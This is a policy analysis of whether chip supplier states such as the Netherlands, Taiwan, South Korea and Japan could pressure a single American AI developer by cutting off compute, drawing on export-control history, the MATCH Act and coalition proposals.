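A leading developer might fall behind its own plans faster than the middle column suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Spending is an imperfect measure of compute because prices change, but if a company planned to quadruple its compute in a year and received no deliveries, it would end the year with only a quarter of the compute it had planned.

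These figures assume that the company gets no new compute, although it could probably rent some. Suppose it has 100 units, had planned to reach 250 within a year, and gets half of the planned increase from other sources. It would end the year with 175 units, or 70 percent of its plan.

A short cut-off would also do less lasting damage. If the company missed three months of deliveries and then received all later deliveries on schedule, it would be at 80 percent of its plan when deliveries resumed and at about 90 percent by the end of the year. But getting back on schedule might be difficult, because other customers would have taken its place in the queue.

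### Ageing chips and better software

The chips already in use would gradually fail or become too expensive to run, but this would make little difference in the first two years. If the company lost 5 percent of its chips each year, its share after one year of 2.5-fold growth would be 38 percent instead of 40. Epoch AI found that older generations of Nvidia chips typically make up less than half of Nvidia's total computing power about four years after their introduction. That happens because so many newer chips are added, and it is weak evidence of how long the old ones last.

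Improvements in software matter much more. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster on some measures, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year according to Epoch AI. A company with a fixed stock of chips could therefore do considerably more with them each year.

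Whether better software weakens the threat depends on what the supplier state wants. If the company mainly fears losing to its rivals, better software helps it only to the extent that they lack it. If software efficiency tripled in a year, the company's 100 units of compute would do the work of 300, but a rival that had grown to 250 units would do the work of 750. The company would still have 40 percent of the rival's effective compute.

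If the supplier state wants to prevent a dangerous model, the company's absolute capability matters more. Suppose the model would take five times as much compute as the company has today. If software progress were threefold a year and the company's chip stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the company could train the model after about 10 months. Without new chips, it would need about 18 months, so a cut-off would delay the model by about eight months. If software progress were 60-fold a year, the company would need less than five months even without new chips, and a cut-off would delay the model by less than a month. The real delay might be somewhat longer, because a company short of compute could run fewer experiments and might make slower software progress.

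### If AI progress speeds up

Some forecasters expect AI to change so fast that even the shorter delays would be too long. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Before the update, even the author who expected the fastest progress had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%.

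If TSMC refused a developer's new orders on 1 January 2027, deliveries would stop around the beginning of June. A developer that had planned to grow its compute 2.5-fold that year would still have 59 percent of the planned amount at the end of it. If the forecast is right, the developer might automate its research before the shortage became serious. Barnett points out that a model capable of this could then drive rapid progress just by running, without another large training run. It could run on a cluster of only a few processors.

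Automated research would also speed up software progress, which, as the calculation above shows, would make a cut-off much less useful for delaying a particular model. If a supplier state waited for clear evidence of danger, the company might already have all the chips it needed.

The same forecast can make a company more afraid of a cut-off. If AI systems do the research, a company with more compute can run more of them, and one that loses a few months' supply could fall behind for good. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently been doubling about every month. If such agents used 5 percent of a company's compute and their use kept doubling monthly, they would need all of it in just over four months. That pace can't last, but it suggests how quickly a company that can't add chips could run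 short of compute.

In the model where a company complies if (p − r) × L > C, fast progress raises L, the harm from denial, for a company in a close race. It also raises C, the harm from complying, because halting a training run for six months would hurt such a company more. If both doubled, the company's decision would not change. Fast progress therefore strengthens the threat mainly when the company could meet the demand with little harm to itself, for example by publishing safety tests or admitting inspectors. The threat gains much less force when the supplier state wants the company to stop training, which is probably what a government worried about an imminent danger would want most.

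All of this assumes that the company takes the threat seriously while it still has plenty of chips. A threat made early enough could affect decisions about data centres and financing, which the company has to make a year or more ahead, but one made a few weeks before a training run ends would have little effect on that run.

### Replacing a chokepoint with AI's help

AI could also help the company do without the supplier. The easiest way would be to adapt its software to other makes of chip, as Anthropic has done. That took Anthropic years, but coding agents could presumably help another developer do it much faster. AI can speed up chip design too, but making the new chip would still require a foundry, memory and lithography machines.

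Replacing those would take far longer, because much of the work is physical. Barnett notes that new semiconductor manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Suppose a project to copy an EUV machine would normally take ten years, with four for research and design and six for building parts, testing them and setting up production. If AI made the research and design ten times as fast but didn't speed up the rest, the project would still take 6.4 years. More capable AI might also shorten the physical work through better simulations or robots, but even ASML expects to spend about 15 weeks building and testing each machine.

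China's attempt to replace ASML gives some idea of how hard the company is to replace, since the Chinese government has money, a strong motive and former ASML engineers. TrendForce (2025) summarises a Reuters report that a team in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, using components from older ASML systems. As of December 2025, it had produced EUV light but no working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. According to The Economist, most industry experts think a fully functional machine could be a decade away, although they admit that China has moved faster than they expected.

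In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate prototype of just the light source and claimed that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it produces 15 watts, while ASML's production machines use hundreds. More light lets a machine expose more wafers an hour, so a 15-watt source would be far too slow for a commercial plant. The company hopes to commercialise it in three to five years. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless.

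China has made more progress with the older DUV technology. In July 2026, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines and would deliver the first ones that year to SMIC and two other chipmakers. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had predicted that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. That forecast now looks too pessimistic about China, but it isn't clearly wrong yet, because Chinese production is still small. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts it at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. China plans to have built 20 by 2027, according to *China Has Made Its Biggest Breakthrough Yet In Homegrown Chip Manufacturing* (Griessel, 2026).

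Even if these machines worked well, an American AI developer would gain little from them, because it would need a foundry willing to use them and US government permission to buy the chips. An American replacement for ASML would start with one advantage over the Chinese project, because engineers who know the EUV light source already work in the United States. Casteels (2026) points out in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that ASML's San Diego division develops the light source as well as building it. The American project would still need Zeiss's mirrors.

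## What the host state and the company could do in return

The US government could answer a threat against one of its companies with tariffs or export controls within weeks, without waiting for an American replacement for ASML. A supplier state that expected this might back down before stopping any shipments. The best evidence on whether such a state could withstand such retaliation comes from the negotiations of 2022 to 2024, in which the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop selling DUV machines to China. The Dutch government had authority over ASML and good reason to resist, so any leverage ASML gave it over Washington should have shown in those talks.

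### The negotiations over DUV machines

The pressure started with EUV machines. According to van der Lugt (2024, *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*), the Dutch government approved a licence to export them to China in 2018. After meetings with US defence officials that winter, it agreed not to renew the licence when it expired in June 2019, and ASML never shipped a machine under it.

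In October 2022, the US government restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asked its allies to do the same. President Joe Biden brought up deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, at the White House in January 2023. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached an unpublished deal with the Dutch later that month, and the Dutch licensing rule followed in June.

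Dylan interviewed senior former officials of both governments to find out whether ASML had helped the Dutch in these talks. Their accounts support the view that, without American pressure, the Netherlands would not have restricted the machines when it did. The Dutch had a lot to lose, since ASML made 70 percent of its immersion DUV sales in China in 2024 and spent €16 billion that year on suppliers, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

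The Dutch seem to have got something in return. The US controls of October 2022 hurt American equipment makers first, and Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, called them a "down payment" towards allied cooperation. The Dutch rule came five months after the deal, and in September 2023 the Dutch government issued new licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 to 29 percent in a year. Even the American rule of October 2023, which covered older ASML machines without Dutch consent, was useful to Dutch ministers, who could tell China that the United States had forced them.

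Dylan's interviews undermine most of this. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the delay was not a Dutch victory. The late shipments angered American officials, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, about them in November 2023. Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink too, and the Dutch government revoked the licences in January 2024.

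The United States could have used the FDPR against ASML's sales from the start. One former official called it a "pistol on the table". Asked why they had held back, the former US officials mainly cited Biden's commitment to alliances and some concern that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

This striking result comes from a small study. Dylan spent a few weeks on it and does not say how many people took part, and former officials have little reason to admit that a small ally worried them. The dispute also concerned Chinese customers. Withholding machines from American or Taiwanese chipmakers would have been a huge escalation over sales to China, and the Dutch never threatened it. The interviews therefore show that an unspoken threat counted for little, but not how Washington would have reacted to an explicit one. Several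 of the officials wished they had turned to the FDPR sooner, and a president who cared less about allies would have done so, so the choice of administration probably makes the Dutch look stronger than they were.

Dylan concludes that a smaller state has leverage over a larger one only if the larger state cannot easily replace the input being cut off and would lose more from the cut-off than the smaller state, and if the smaller state can withstand escalation for as long as the dispute lasts.

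Targeting one company makes the second condition easier to meet, because the company has far more at stake than TSMC or Samsung, which would lose only one customer. It does little to help meet the third. A Dutch ban on new EUV machines would take about 11 months to affect data centres, while the tariffs in the Greenland dispute were due to start 15 days after President Trump announced them. The Netherlands might therefore have to endure tariffs for most of a year before the target company lost any chips. Taiwan, acting through TSMC, would have to hold out for two to five months.

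### How the United States could hit ASML

ASML makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, which funded early research on the technology. ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Wilton, Connecticut, and a subsidiary in San Jose develops the electron-beam tools that find defects at EUV scale. The machines also depend on chips that American companies design with American software.

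If the US government forbade ASML's San Diego plant to export light sources, ASML could not finish EUV machines once its stock ran out. The government would not need the FDPR to do this, because the light sources are American goods. But the same order would deprive Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plant of new machines, and over time it would leave American AI companies short of chips. Dylan describes a Dutch refusal to deliver EUV machines as "mutually assured destruction at best", and stopping the light sources would be the US retaliation in that exchange.

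The FDPR gives Washington a much more selective way to retaliate. It could require American licences for ASML's sales to China and refuse them, which would hurt ASML without harming American chipmakers, who might even get their machines sooner. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk from such a ban at up to $9 billion. The Dutch government has no measure as precise. However, the FDPR cannot make ASML deliver a machine that the Dutch government has refused to license.

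### Whether being indispensable is leverage

Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel are more optimistic about Europe's position. As Casteels summarises their argument, the United States needs Dutch cooperation to keep ASML's advanced machines out of China, and that need gives Europe leverage. They call this sovereignty through indispensability.

Casteels accepts the reasoning but objects that it confuses Europe with the Netherlands. Member states control exports, and Washington prefers to deal with one capital at a time. The United States could do without Dutch consent much more easily than the Netherlands could replace American markets, parts and regulatory goodwill. European customers cannot make up the difference, because they provided less than 1 percent of ASML's 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion.

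Van der Lugt's history supports the first objection. During the DUV talks, the larger EU countries worried more about what American green subsidies would do to their carmakers, and saw ASML as something they could trade for help with that. According to van der Lugt, the US government even brought its support for Ukraine into these negotiations over one company's exports.

Poitiers and Schenk still have a point about cooperation. American officials spent months negotiating a Dutch rule when they could have imposed their own, and they withdrew theirs once the Dutch rule covered the same machines, so they evidently valued Dutch consent. But being able to bargain over the terms of helping Washington gives a state only limited leverage. A threat against an American AI company would require the US government to tolerate something it had never asked for, and the negotiations include no example of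 the Dutch achieving that.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, still before the US Congress, tests the same relationship again, under an administration less attached to its allies. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Casteels says the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) would then cover any machine with even one American component, which includes nearly everything ASML builds.

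The MATCH Act had cleared a committee by June. In July, lawmakers moved to fold it and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's protest. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the Asian provisions in the two versions. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) explains that the MATCH Act still looked unlikely to pass until November, when a scandal over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China through Singapore strengthened the advocates of tighter controls.

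On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that this was the last approval needed to attach them to the defense bill, and that negotiators had softened the servicing rule. ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China, whereas the earlier text had banned the work. Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

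Dutch objections have grown stronger as the bill has advanced. In June, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to lobby against it and complained that it relied on coercion. China had brought ASML €27 billion over the previous three years, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The Dutch royal family also lobbied against the bill, Reiners reports. On 18 November the foreign ministry called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners", and eight days later Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". But he was also preparing for the bill to pass, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (2026).

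On 30 November, EU trade ministers discussed a possible joint response to the Match Act, a US bill that endangers about a fifth of ASML's sales. Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma felt supported by the large member states and the EU's trade commissioner, but would not name any measures. The Dutch had less European backing in 2023. Even so, the reported statements contain no threat to withhold ASML's machines from American plants. A government that has not made that threat to protect its most valuable company would probably hesitate to make it over another country's AI developer.

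The Netherlands has moved closer to the United States on chip policy. On 23 June, during the same visit, Sjoerdsma signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance launched in December 2025 to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and reduce reliance on China. The European Commission joined the same day, and Japan and South Korea were already members. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the cabinet hoped a reputation as a reliable partner would persuade Congress to leave ASML alone. Cutting off an American company would destroy that reputation.

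The MATCH Act could weaken US leverage over the Netherlands. While ASML can sell to China, the US government can threaten to stop those sales, which gives the Netherlands a reason to cooperate. If the act ended the sales, Washington would lose that threat. The softer rule on servicing would preserve some leverage, because Washington could grant or refuse permission depending on how the Dutch government acted. Reiners adds that the White House would have discretion over how strictly to apply the act. He also expects that China would retaliate against the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing Chinese plants, as it did over Nexperia. A dispute with China would leave the Dutch government badly placed to start another with the United States.

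### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

The Asian supplier states depend on the United States for defence even more directly than the Netherlands does, and all three have recently promised large investments there in return for lower tariffs.

| Supplier state | Military dependence | Investment promised in the United States | Exposure of its chip companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | NATO member | Part of a wider EU agreement | American parts and licences; about 20% of ASML's sales are in China |
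| Taiwan | The United States is its main arms supplier but has no treaty duty to defend it | $250 billion by Taiwanese companies (January 2026) | About three-quarters of TSMC's revenue comes from North America |
| South Korea | Treaty ally with about 28,500 US troops | $350 billion (2025) | American memory buyers; US permission for equipment in Chinese plants |
| Japan | Treaty ally with about 55,000 US troops | $550 billion (2025) | The MATCH Act would restrict Tokyo Electron's sales to China |

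Taiwan has the best legal and practical means of singling out an AI developer, but it is also the most constrained in using them. Its leaders have long hoped that the world's need for TSMC's chips gives the United States a reason to defend the island. Ordering TSMC to stop serving an American company would make Americans resent that dependence and strengthen the case for moving TSMC's most advanced production to Arizona. The US government could also retaliate without threatening to abandon Taiwan. Delaying one arms delivery would frighten Taiwanese voters and investors, and American officials could plausibly deny that the delay was connected to the order.

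South Korea has seen how quickly its trade terms can change. In January 2026, Trump threatened to raise tariffs on South Korean cars and other goods from 15 to 25 percent because the National Assembly was taking too long to approve the investment deal. Samsung and SK Hynix are also exposed in China, where they make a large share of their ordinary memory with American equipment. In August 2025, the US government announced that it would end their standing permission to import this equipment. It then gave them yearly approvals, which it could let lapse.

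Japan's photoresist and wafer makers are harder to hurt directly because foundries everywhere need their products, so the pressure would fall on other Japanese industries, especially cars. Under the 2025 deal, the United States may raise tariffs if Japan declines to fund a project the American president has chosen.

The investment promises also give these governments something to withhold. South Korea could slow the money it has pledged if Washington imposed tariffs over an AI company, and the chip plants that TSMC and Samsung are building in the United States depend on engineers and suppliers from Taiwan and South Korea. But a government that held back both chips and investment would turn a dispute with one company into a dispute with the United States. A retaliatory tariff on South Korean memory would raise costs for American data centres, so Washington would more likely target products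 unrelated to AI. Researchers call extending a dispute into unrelated areas horizontal escalation, and it favours the country that has more ties it can cut.

### What the company could do itself

An AI developer has little leverage as a customer. TSMC took in about $39 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. If half of that spending went to accelerators and TSMC received an eighth of their price, Anthropic's business would be worth about $0.6 billion a quarter to TSMC, or 1.6 percent of its revenue. Both fractions are guesses, but even a share several times higher would be below the 14 percent of TSMC's revenue that came from Huawei in 2019, and TSMC grew after losing Huawei.

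The memory makers are more vulnerable. They are sold out for 2027, so losing a customer would cost them nothing for now. But their industry has always swung between shortage and glut, and a plant they start building today, partly because of the long-term plans of OpenAI and its rivals, will not reach full output for years. Samsung would therefore take a developer's threat to move its future orders to Micron more seriously than a threat to cancel this year's, and the threat would be much stronger if the shortage ended.

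Some of the company's investors are based in the supplier states. SoftBank of Japan has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI, and a cut-off that halved OpenAI's value would cost SoftBank's shareholders and lenders, many of them Japanese, far more than a photoresist maker would lose in sales. SK Telecom, which belongs to the same group as SK Hynix, invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023. These investors could reach ministers whom an American chief executive could not. The Dutch supplier ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral in 2025, so the target company could portray any Dutch measure as a favour to a competitor.

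The company could also stop selling its models in the supplier state. Casteels recalls that an American order in June 2026 cut Europeans off from Anthropic's most capable models for nearly three weeks, so a withdrawal is technically easy. The harm would depend on how good the alternatives were. For now, most Dutch or Taiwanese customers could quickly switch to another American model, and the company would lose them to its rivals. A withdrawal would do much more harm if the company were far ahead of other developers, for instance in finding security flaws or designing chips. If the supplier state already thought the company too powerful, seeing its hospitals lose a service overnight might also confirm that view.

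The company's best asset is probably its influence at home. A company that is in favour can change American policy, though it can lose most of that power within months. Senator Jim Banks's bill to restrict chip sales to China was dropped from the defence package in 2025. In December 2026 he told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the bill. The White House had backed Nvidia. A year later, after the smuggling scandal, the Senate was ready to pass a similar measure and Huang no longer opposed it, as Faisal describes.

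### Whether Washington would see an attack on the country

Recent experience suggests that the US government may get involved even if a supplier state names only one company in the hope of avoiding this. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million for breaking EU rules on online platforms. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine "an attack on all American tech platforms and the American people". By the end of the month, the State Department had denied entry to a former EU commissioner who had championed the rules, and the US Trade Representative had named European companies, including Mistral, that might face restrictions in return.

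Investors can also turn a company's dispute with a foreign government into a dispute between governments. In January 2026, two American investment firms asked the US Trade Representative to investigate how South Korea had treated Coupang, an online retailer with an American parent company, after a large leak of customer data. They also gave notice of a claim under the trade agreement between the two countries. An AI developer's shareholders could take similar steps.

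Not every measure against an American company provokes retaliation. In late May 2026, the Dutch government blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, which runs the Netherlands' official login system, because it feared that US law could open Dutch data to American authorities. The US ambassador reportedly had concerns, but Sjoerdsma said nobody raised them when he visited Washington a month later, Gore-Langton reports. The Dutch were protecting their own login system, and the American buyer lost a deal it hadn't completed. A chip cut-off, by contrast, would affect a company's operations in the United States, and officials who see AI as a race with China would almost certainly call it a threat to national security.

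The company's standing with the administration would matter a great deal. X had a politically powerful owner, whereas the US government has restricted Anthropic's models, and some officials might be slow to defend it. Its American rivals could take its customers and its place in TSMC's queue, but they would know that the foreign government, having succeeded once, might target them next. If they stayed quiet, the administration would hear mainly from the targeted company and its cloud suppliers.

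A narrow measure could also lead to a narrower response. In the earlier example, with a gain of 20, lost sales of 5 and damage of 60 from retaliation, the threat was credible only if the chance of retaliation was below 25 percent. If Washington responded to a small measure with a small one that caused damage of 30, the limit would rise to (20 − 5) / 30, or 50 percent. If it responded with broad tariffs and delayed arms deliveries that caused damage of 150, the limit would fall to 10 percent. The damage to Taiwan could be far higher, because its security is at stake.

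## Joint action by supplier states, with or without the host government

A government that would not risk American retaliation alone might risk it with partners. In the earlier example, with a gain of 20, lost sales of 5 and damage of 60 from retaliation, a lone state's threat was credible only if the chance of retaliation was below 25 percent. If all four supplier states acted together and retaliation did the same total damage, split equally, each would lose 15 to retaliation and 5 in sales. Those losses add up to the gain of 20, so the threat would be credible unless retaliation were certain. This assumes that each state still gets the full gain, which makes sense if they all fear the same dangerous model.

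Each member would still be tempted to leave. The United States could direct all 60 at one member, or offer it lower tariffs for leaving. A member that left would keep its sales and would still be safer if the others stopped the model.

### Which partners would matter most

The effect of adding a partner state depends on whether its firms make the same product as the first state's firms or a different one. Every AI accelerator needs both a foundry and memory. If TSMC makes a company's chip and SK Hynix supplies the memory, either Taiwan or South Korea could stop production. Suppose the company sees a 50 percent chance that each government will act after a refusal, and that the two decide independently. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 percent. But if the company could get its chips from either TSMC or Samsung, and its memory from Micron, both governments would have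 to act to stop production, and the chance of that is 25 percent.

Whether either government can stop the chips alone or both must act could decide whether the company complies. In the model where a company complies if (p − r) × L > C, keep L at 100 and C at 30, and suppose each government has a 50 percent chance of cutting off a company that refuses and a 10 percent chance of cutting off one that complies. If either government can stop the chips, the left side is (0.75 − 0.19) × 100 = 56, and the company complies. If both must act, it is (0.25 − 0.01) × 100 = 24, and the company refuses. Real governments would not decide independently, because tariffs on the first to act would frighten the second.

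Taiwan needs South Korea more than any other partner because OpenAI and Anthropic have both looked to Samsung as a manufacturer. South Korea would also have the strongest commercial reason to defect. Anthropic's orders, roughly estimated earlier at 1.6 percent of TSMC's revenue, would add about 19 percent to Samsung's foundry revenue.

If the two states acted together, the company could get a custom chip only from American suppliers, with Intel as the foundry and Micron supplying the memory. Redesigning a chip for Intel's factories would probably take a year or more. The Netherlands and Japan could obstruct this option too by withholding machines, parts and photoresist from Intel and Micron, but that would also harm all of Intel's and Micron's other customers.

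| Combination | What it would close | What the target company could still use | Harm to other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and South Korea | Both main foundries for custom chips, and 83% of high-bandwidth memory | Rented chips and, in time, Intel and Micron | Small |
| Netherlands and Japan | New machines, parts and photoresist for every foundry | Its usual share of a shrinking supply | Very large |
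| Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands | The foundries and memory, plus machines for an American replacement | Rented chips | Small unless the Dutch carry out their part |
| All four | All of these, plus photoresist and wafers | Rented chips | Small unless the Dutch or Japanese carry out their part |

If Taiwan alone demanded that Nvidia keep its processors from the target company, Nvidia could threaten to move some of its orders to Samsung. It could not do so if South Korea made the same demand. The main gap in any joint action that tries to spare other customers is that the target could still rent chips.

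So far the supplier states have coordinated mostly under American leadership. Reiners (2026) reports in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that France dropped its objections to the EU joining Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain alliance, after receiving informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American export controls. The EU's negotiator, Roberto Viola, also wanted guaranteed access to advanced American chips and AI models but did not get it.

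The MATCH Act has brought European governments closer together. On 4 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that his cabinet would write to Congress about the bill and spoke of solidarity from several European countries, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). A letter requires very little of those countries. Four days earlier, former ASML chief executive Peter Wennink had blamed European politicians for not better protecting the company from American interference, according to Nieuws.nl's *Oud-topman Wennink verwijt Europa nalatigheid bij beschermen ASML* (2026).

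### Coalitions to stop dangerous AI

Amadori and co-authors propose a coalition that would not need American consent. Through it, "middle powers", states that cannot win a race to build advanced AI, would try to prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a developer or state crossed agreed red lines, members would first tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, and finally move to broad embargoes and full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

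Members would agree in advance on the penalty for each breach and impose it together. This would reduce, but not remove, a supplier state's temptation to back down once its threat has failed, because backing down would also break a promise to its partners. The United States could still make leaving attractive to one member at a time.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. The four supplier states have roughly 7 percent of GDP and less than 3 percent of the population. Adding the rest of the EU would bring them to about a quarter of GDP but only about 8 percent of the population, so they would still need another billion people, which India could provide. A membership this large would help them withstand retaliation, but most of the new members would have no chips or machines to withhold.

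The proposal is aimed mainly at countries. Its trade restrictions would apply to every American developer, whatever each company did, as long as the United States did not join. Its targeted sanctions could apply to a single company, so a coalition that wanted to keep the dispute small could begin with them.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that the US government would not let another country dictate its AI policy, because AI is too important strategically and defying foreigners over it is too easy a win at home. He credits the paper from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest about what success would take, including a threat to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. His objection applies most strongly to demands on the American government. A demand that one company publish its safety tests would give American politicians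 less to defy, though the row over the EU's fine on X suggests they might defy it anyway.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. In its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China, and expect other states to follow. They think an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A cut-off aimed at one American company would gain even less time if its American rivals were close behind and did not stop too.

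According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, members would have to ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that about 30 models had exceeded at least tenfold by 2025. They would also have to monitor the factories that make AI chips and track sales of chips and chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues leave room on the governing council for states with particular leverage over AI, so the Netherlands or Taiwan could gain a formal say.

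Article XII would let members restrict trade with "a state or actor" and freeze its assets if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. "Actor" could clearly include a company. But the draft also obliges each member to stop such work on its own territory, so if the United States had joined, it would have to act against an American company before anyone else did. MIRI argues separately that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud access could work without every country joining. That argument does not help the four supplier states much, because the largest cloud companies are American.

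### Coalitions to obtain access

Other proposals would use the chip supply to gain more access to American AI, which puts the supplier states on the same side as the AI companies. Forethought, a research organisation, expects American companies to develop superintelligence and make the United States overwhelmingly rich and powerful. It advises allied democracies to help the United States stay ahead of China in exchange for guaranteed access to the best models. It says the allies should be ready to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead if Washington refused. They might later demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

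The plan targets a country and treats AI companies as potential allies because they want foreign customers. It recommends investing in these companies and hosting their data centres in return for promises of access. A government that followed this advice would have more to lose from cutting one of them off, but it could also use its shares or permits to put pressure on the company.

Arend Jan Boekestijn, a Dutch historian and former member of parliament, makes a similar proposal in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* (2026). He would stop ASML's deliveries to the United States if Europe could not use the most advanced American models. In the deal he wants, Europe would get those models and American AI chips, the United States would keep its access to ASML's machines and maintenance, and the two would agree on exports to China.

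Boekestijn finds no legal basis for the measure in either the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument or Dutch export law. He also acknowledges that the United States could retaliate through ASML's San Diego subsidiary or eventually build its own EUV machines, and that Asian allies would suffer too. He answers these objections only in part, by pointing out that disrupting ASML would also hurt Nvidia and Intel.

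His case has another weakness. It begins with the US government's June 2026 decision to block foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, but he does not mention that the government lifted the block within three weeks.

If the United States refused to make a deal, Boekestijn proposes that Europe negotiate secretly with China and offer some ASML machines in return for critical minerals. He concedes that the Dutch government is a long way from doing so. China would most want EUV machines, but Washington could block that sale by withholding the light sources. Selling China older machines would annoy the US government but would not reduce any American AI company's chip supply.

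A coalition that includes Asian suppliers appears in Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026), an outline of a fictional future by Daan Juijn and colleagues. In the story, Washington forces the Dutch to block more of ASML's exports to China in 2028, and other EU members offer little support. A year later the United States rations AI by country, and a vote to use the EU's trade powers falls short of a qualified majority. By 2031 Washington is demanding control of ASML. The lack of support and the failed vote resemble what happened over DUV machines and Greenland, though the story is not evidence that any of these events will happen.

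To avoid that outcome, Europe 2031 recommends a small group led by the Netherlands, Germany and France, with countries such as Britain, Canada, Norway, Japan and South Korea. The group would use its joint leverage to secure access to frontier AI or "to demand safer, more reliable models". Most of the plan concerns relations with the United States, but the group could make the second demand of a single company. The countries named include three of the four supplier states but not Taiwan, which is in the best position to single out an AI developer.

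The economist Cristina Caffarra attacks this way of thinking in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), though she is writing about a different bargain, in which Europe opens its factories and industrial data to American models and shares the profits. She argues that the profits go to whichever side has better alternatives, that Europe would have no alternatives once its factories depended on one model, and that long-term contracts almost never hold.

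Her reasoning also applies to a deal that exchanges chips for access. The United States could accept ASML's machines for several years, then restrict access to its models once it needed no more machines. The Dutch could make the exchange last longer than a one-off sale would by threatening to stop servicing the machines. Caffarra also thinks Europeans exaggerate their need for American models, because freely available models, many of them Chinese, have narrowed the gap. If she is right, Europe has a better alternative than its leaders assume and less reason to start a trade war over access.

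### How fast a host state can act

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a company's most advanced models in a single evening. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested the model and approved its release beforehand. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreigners from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

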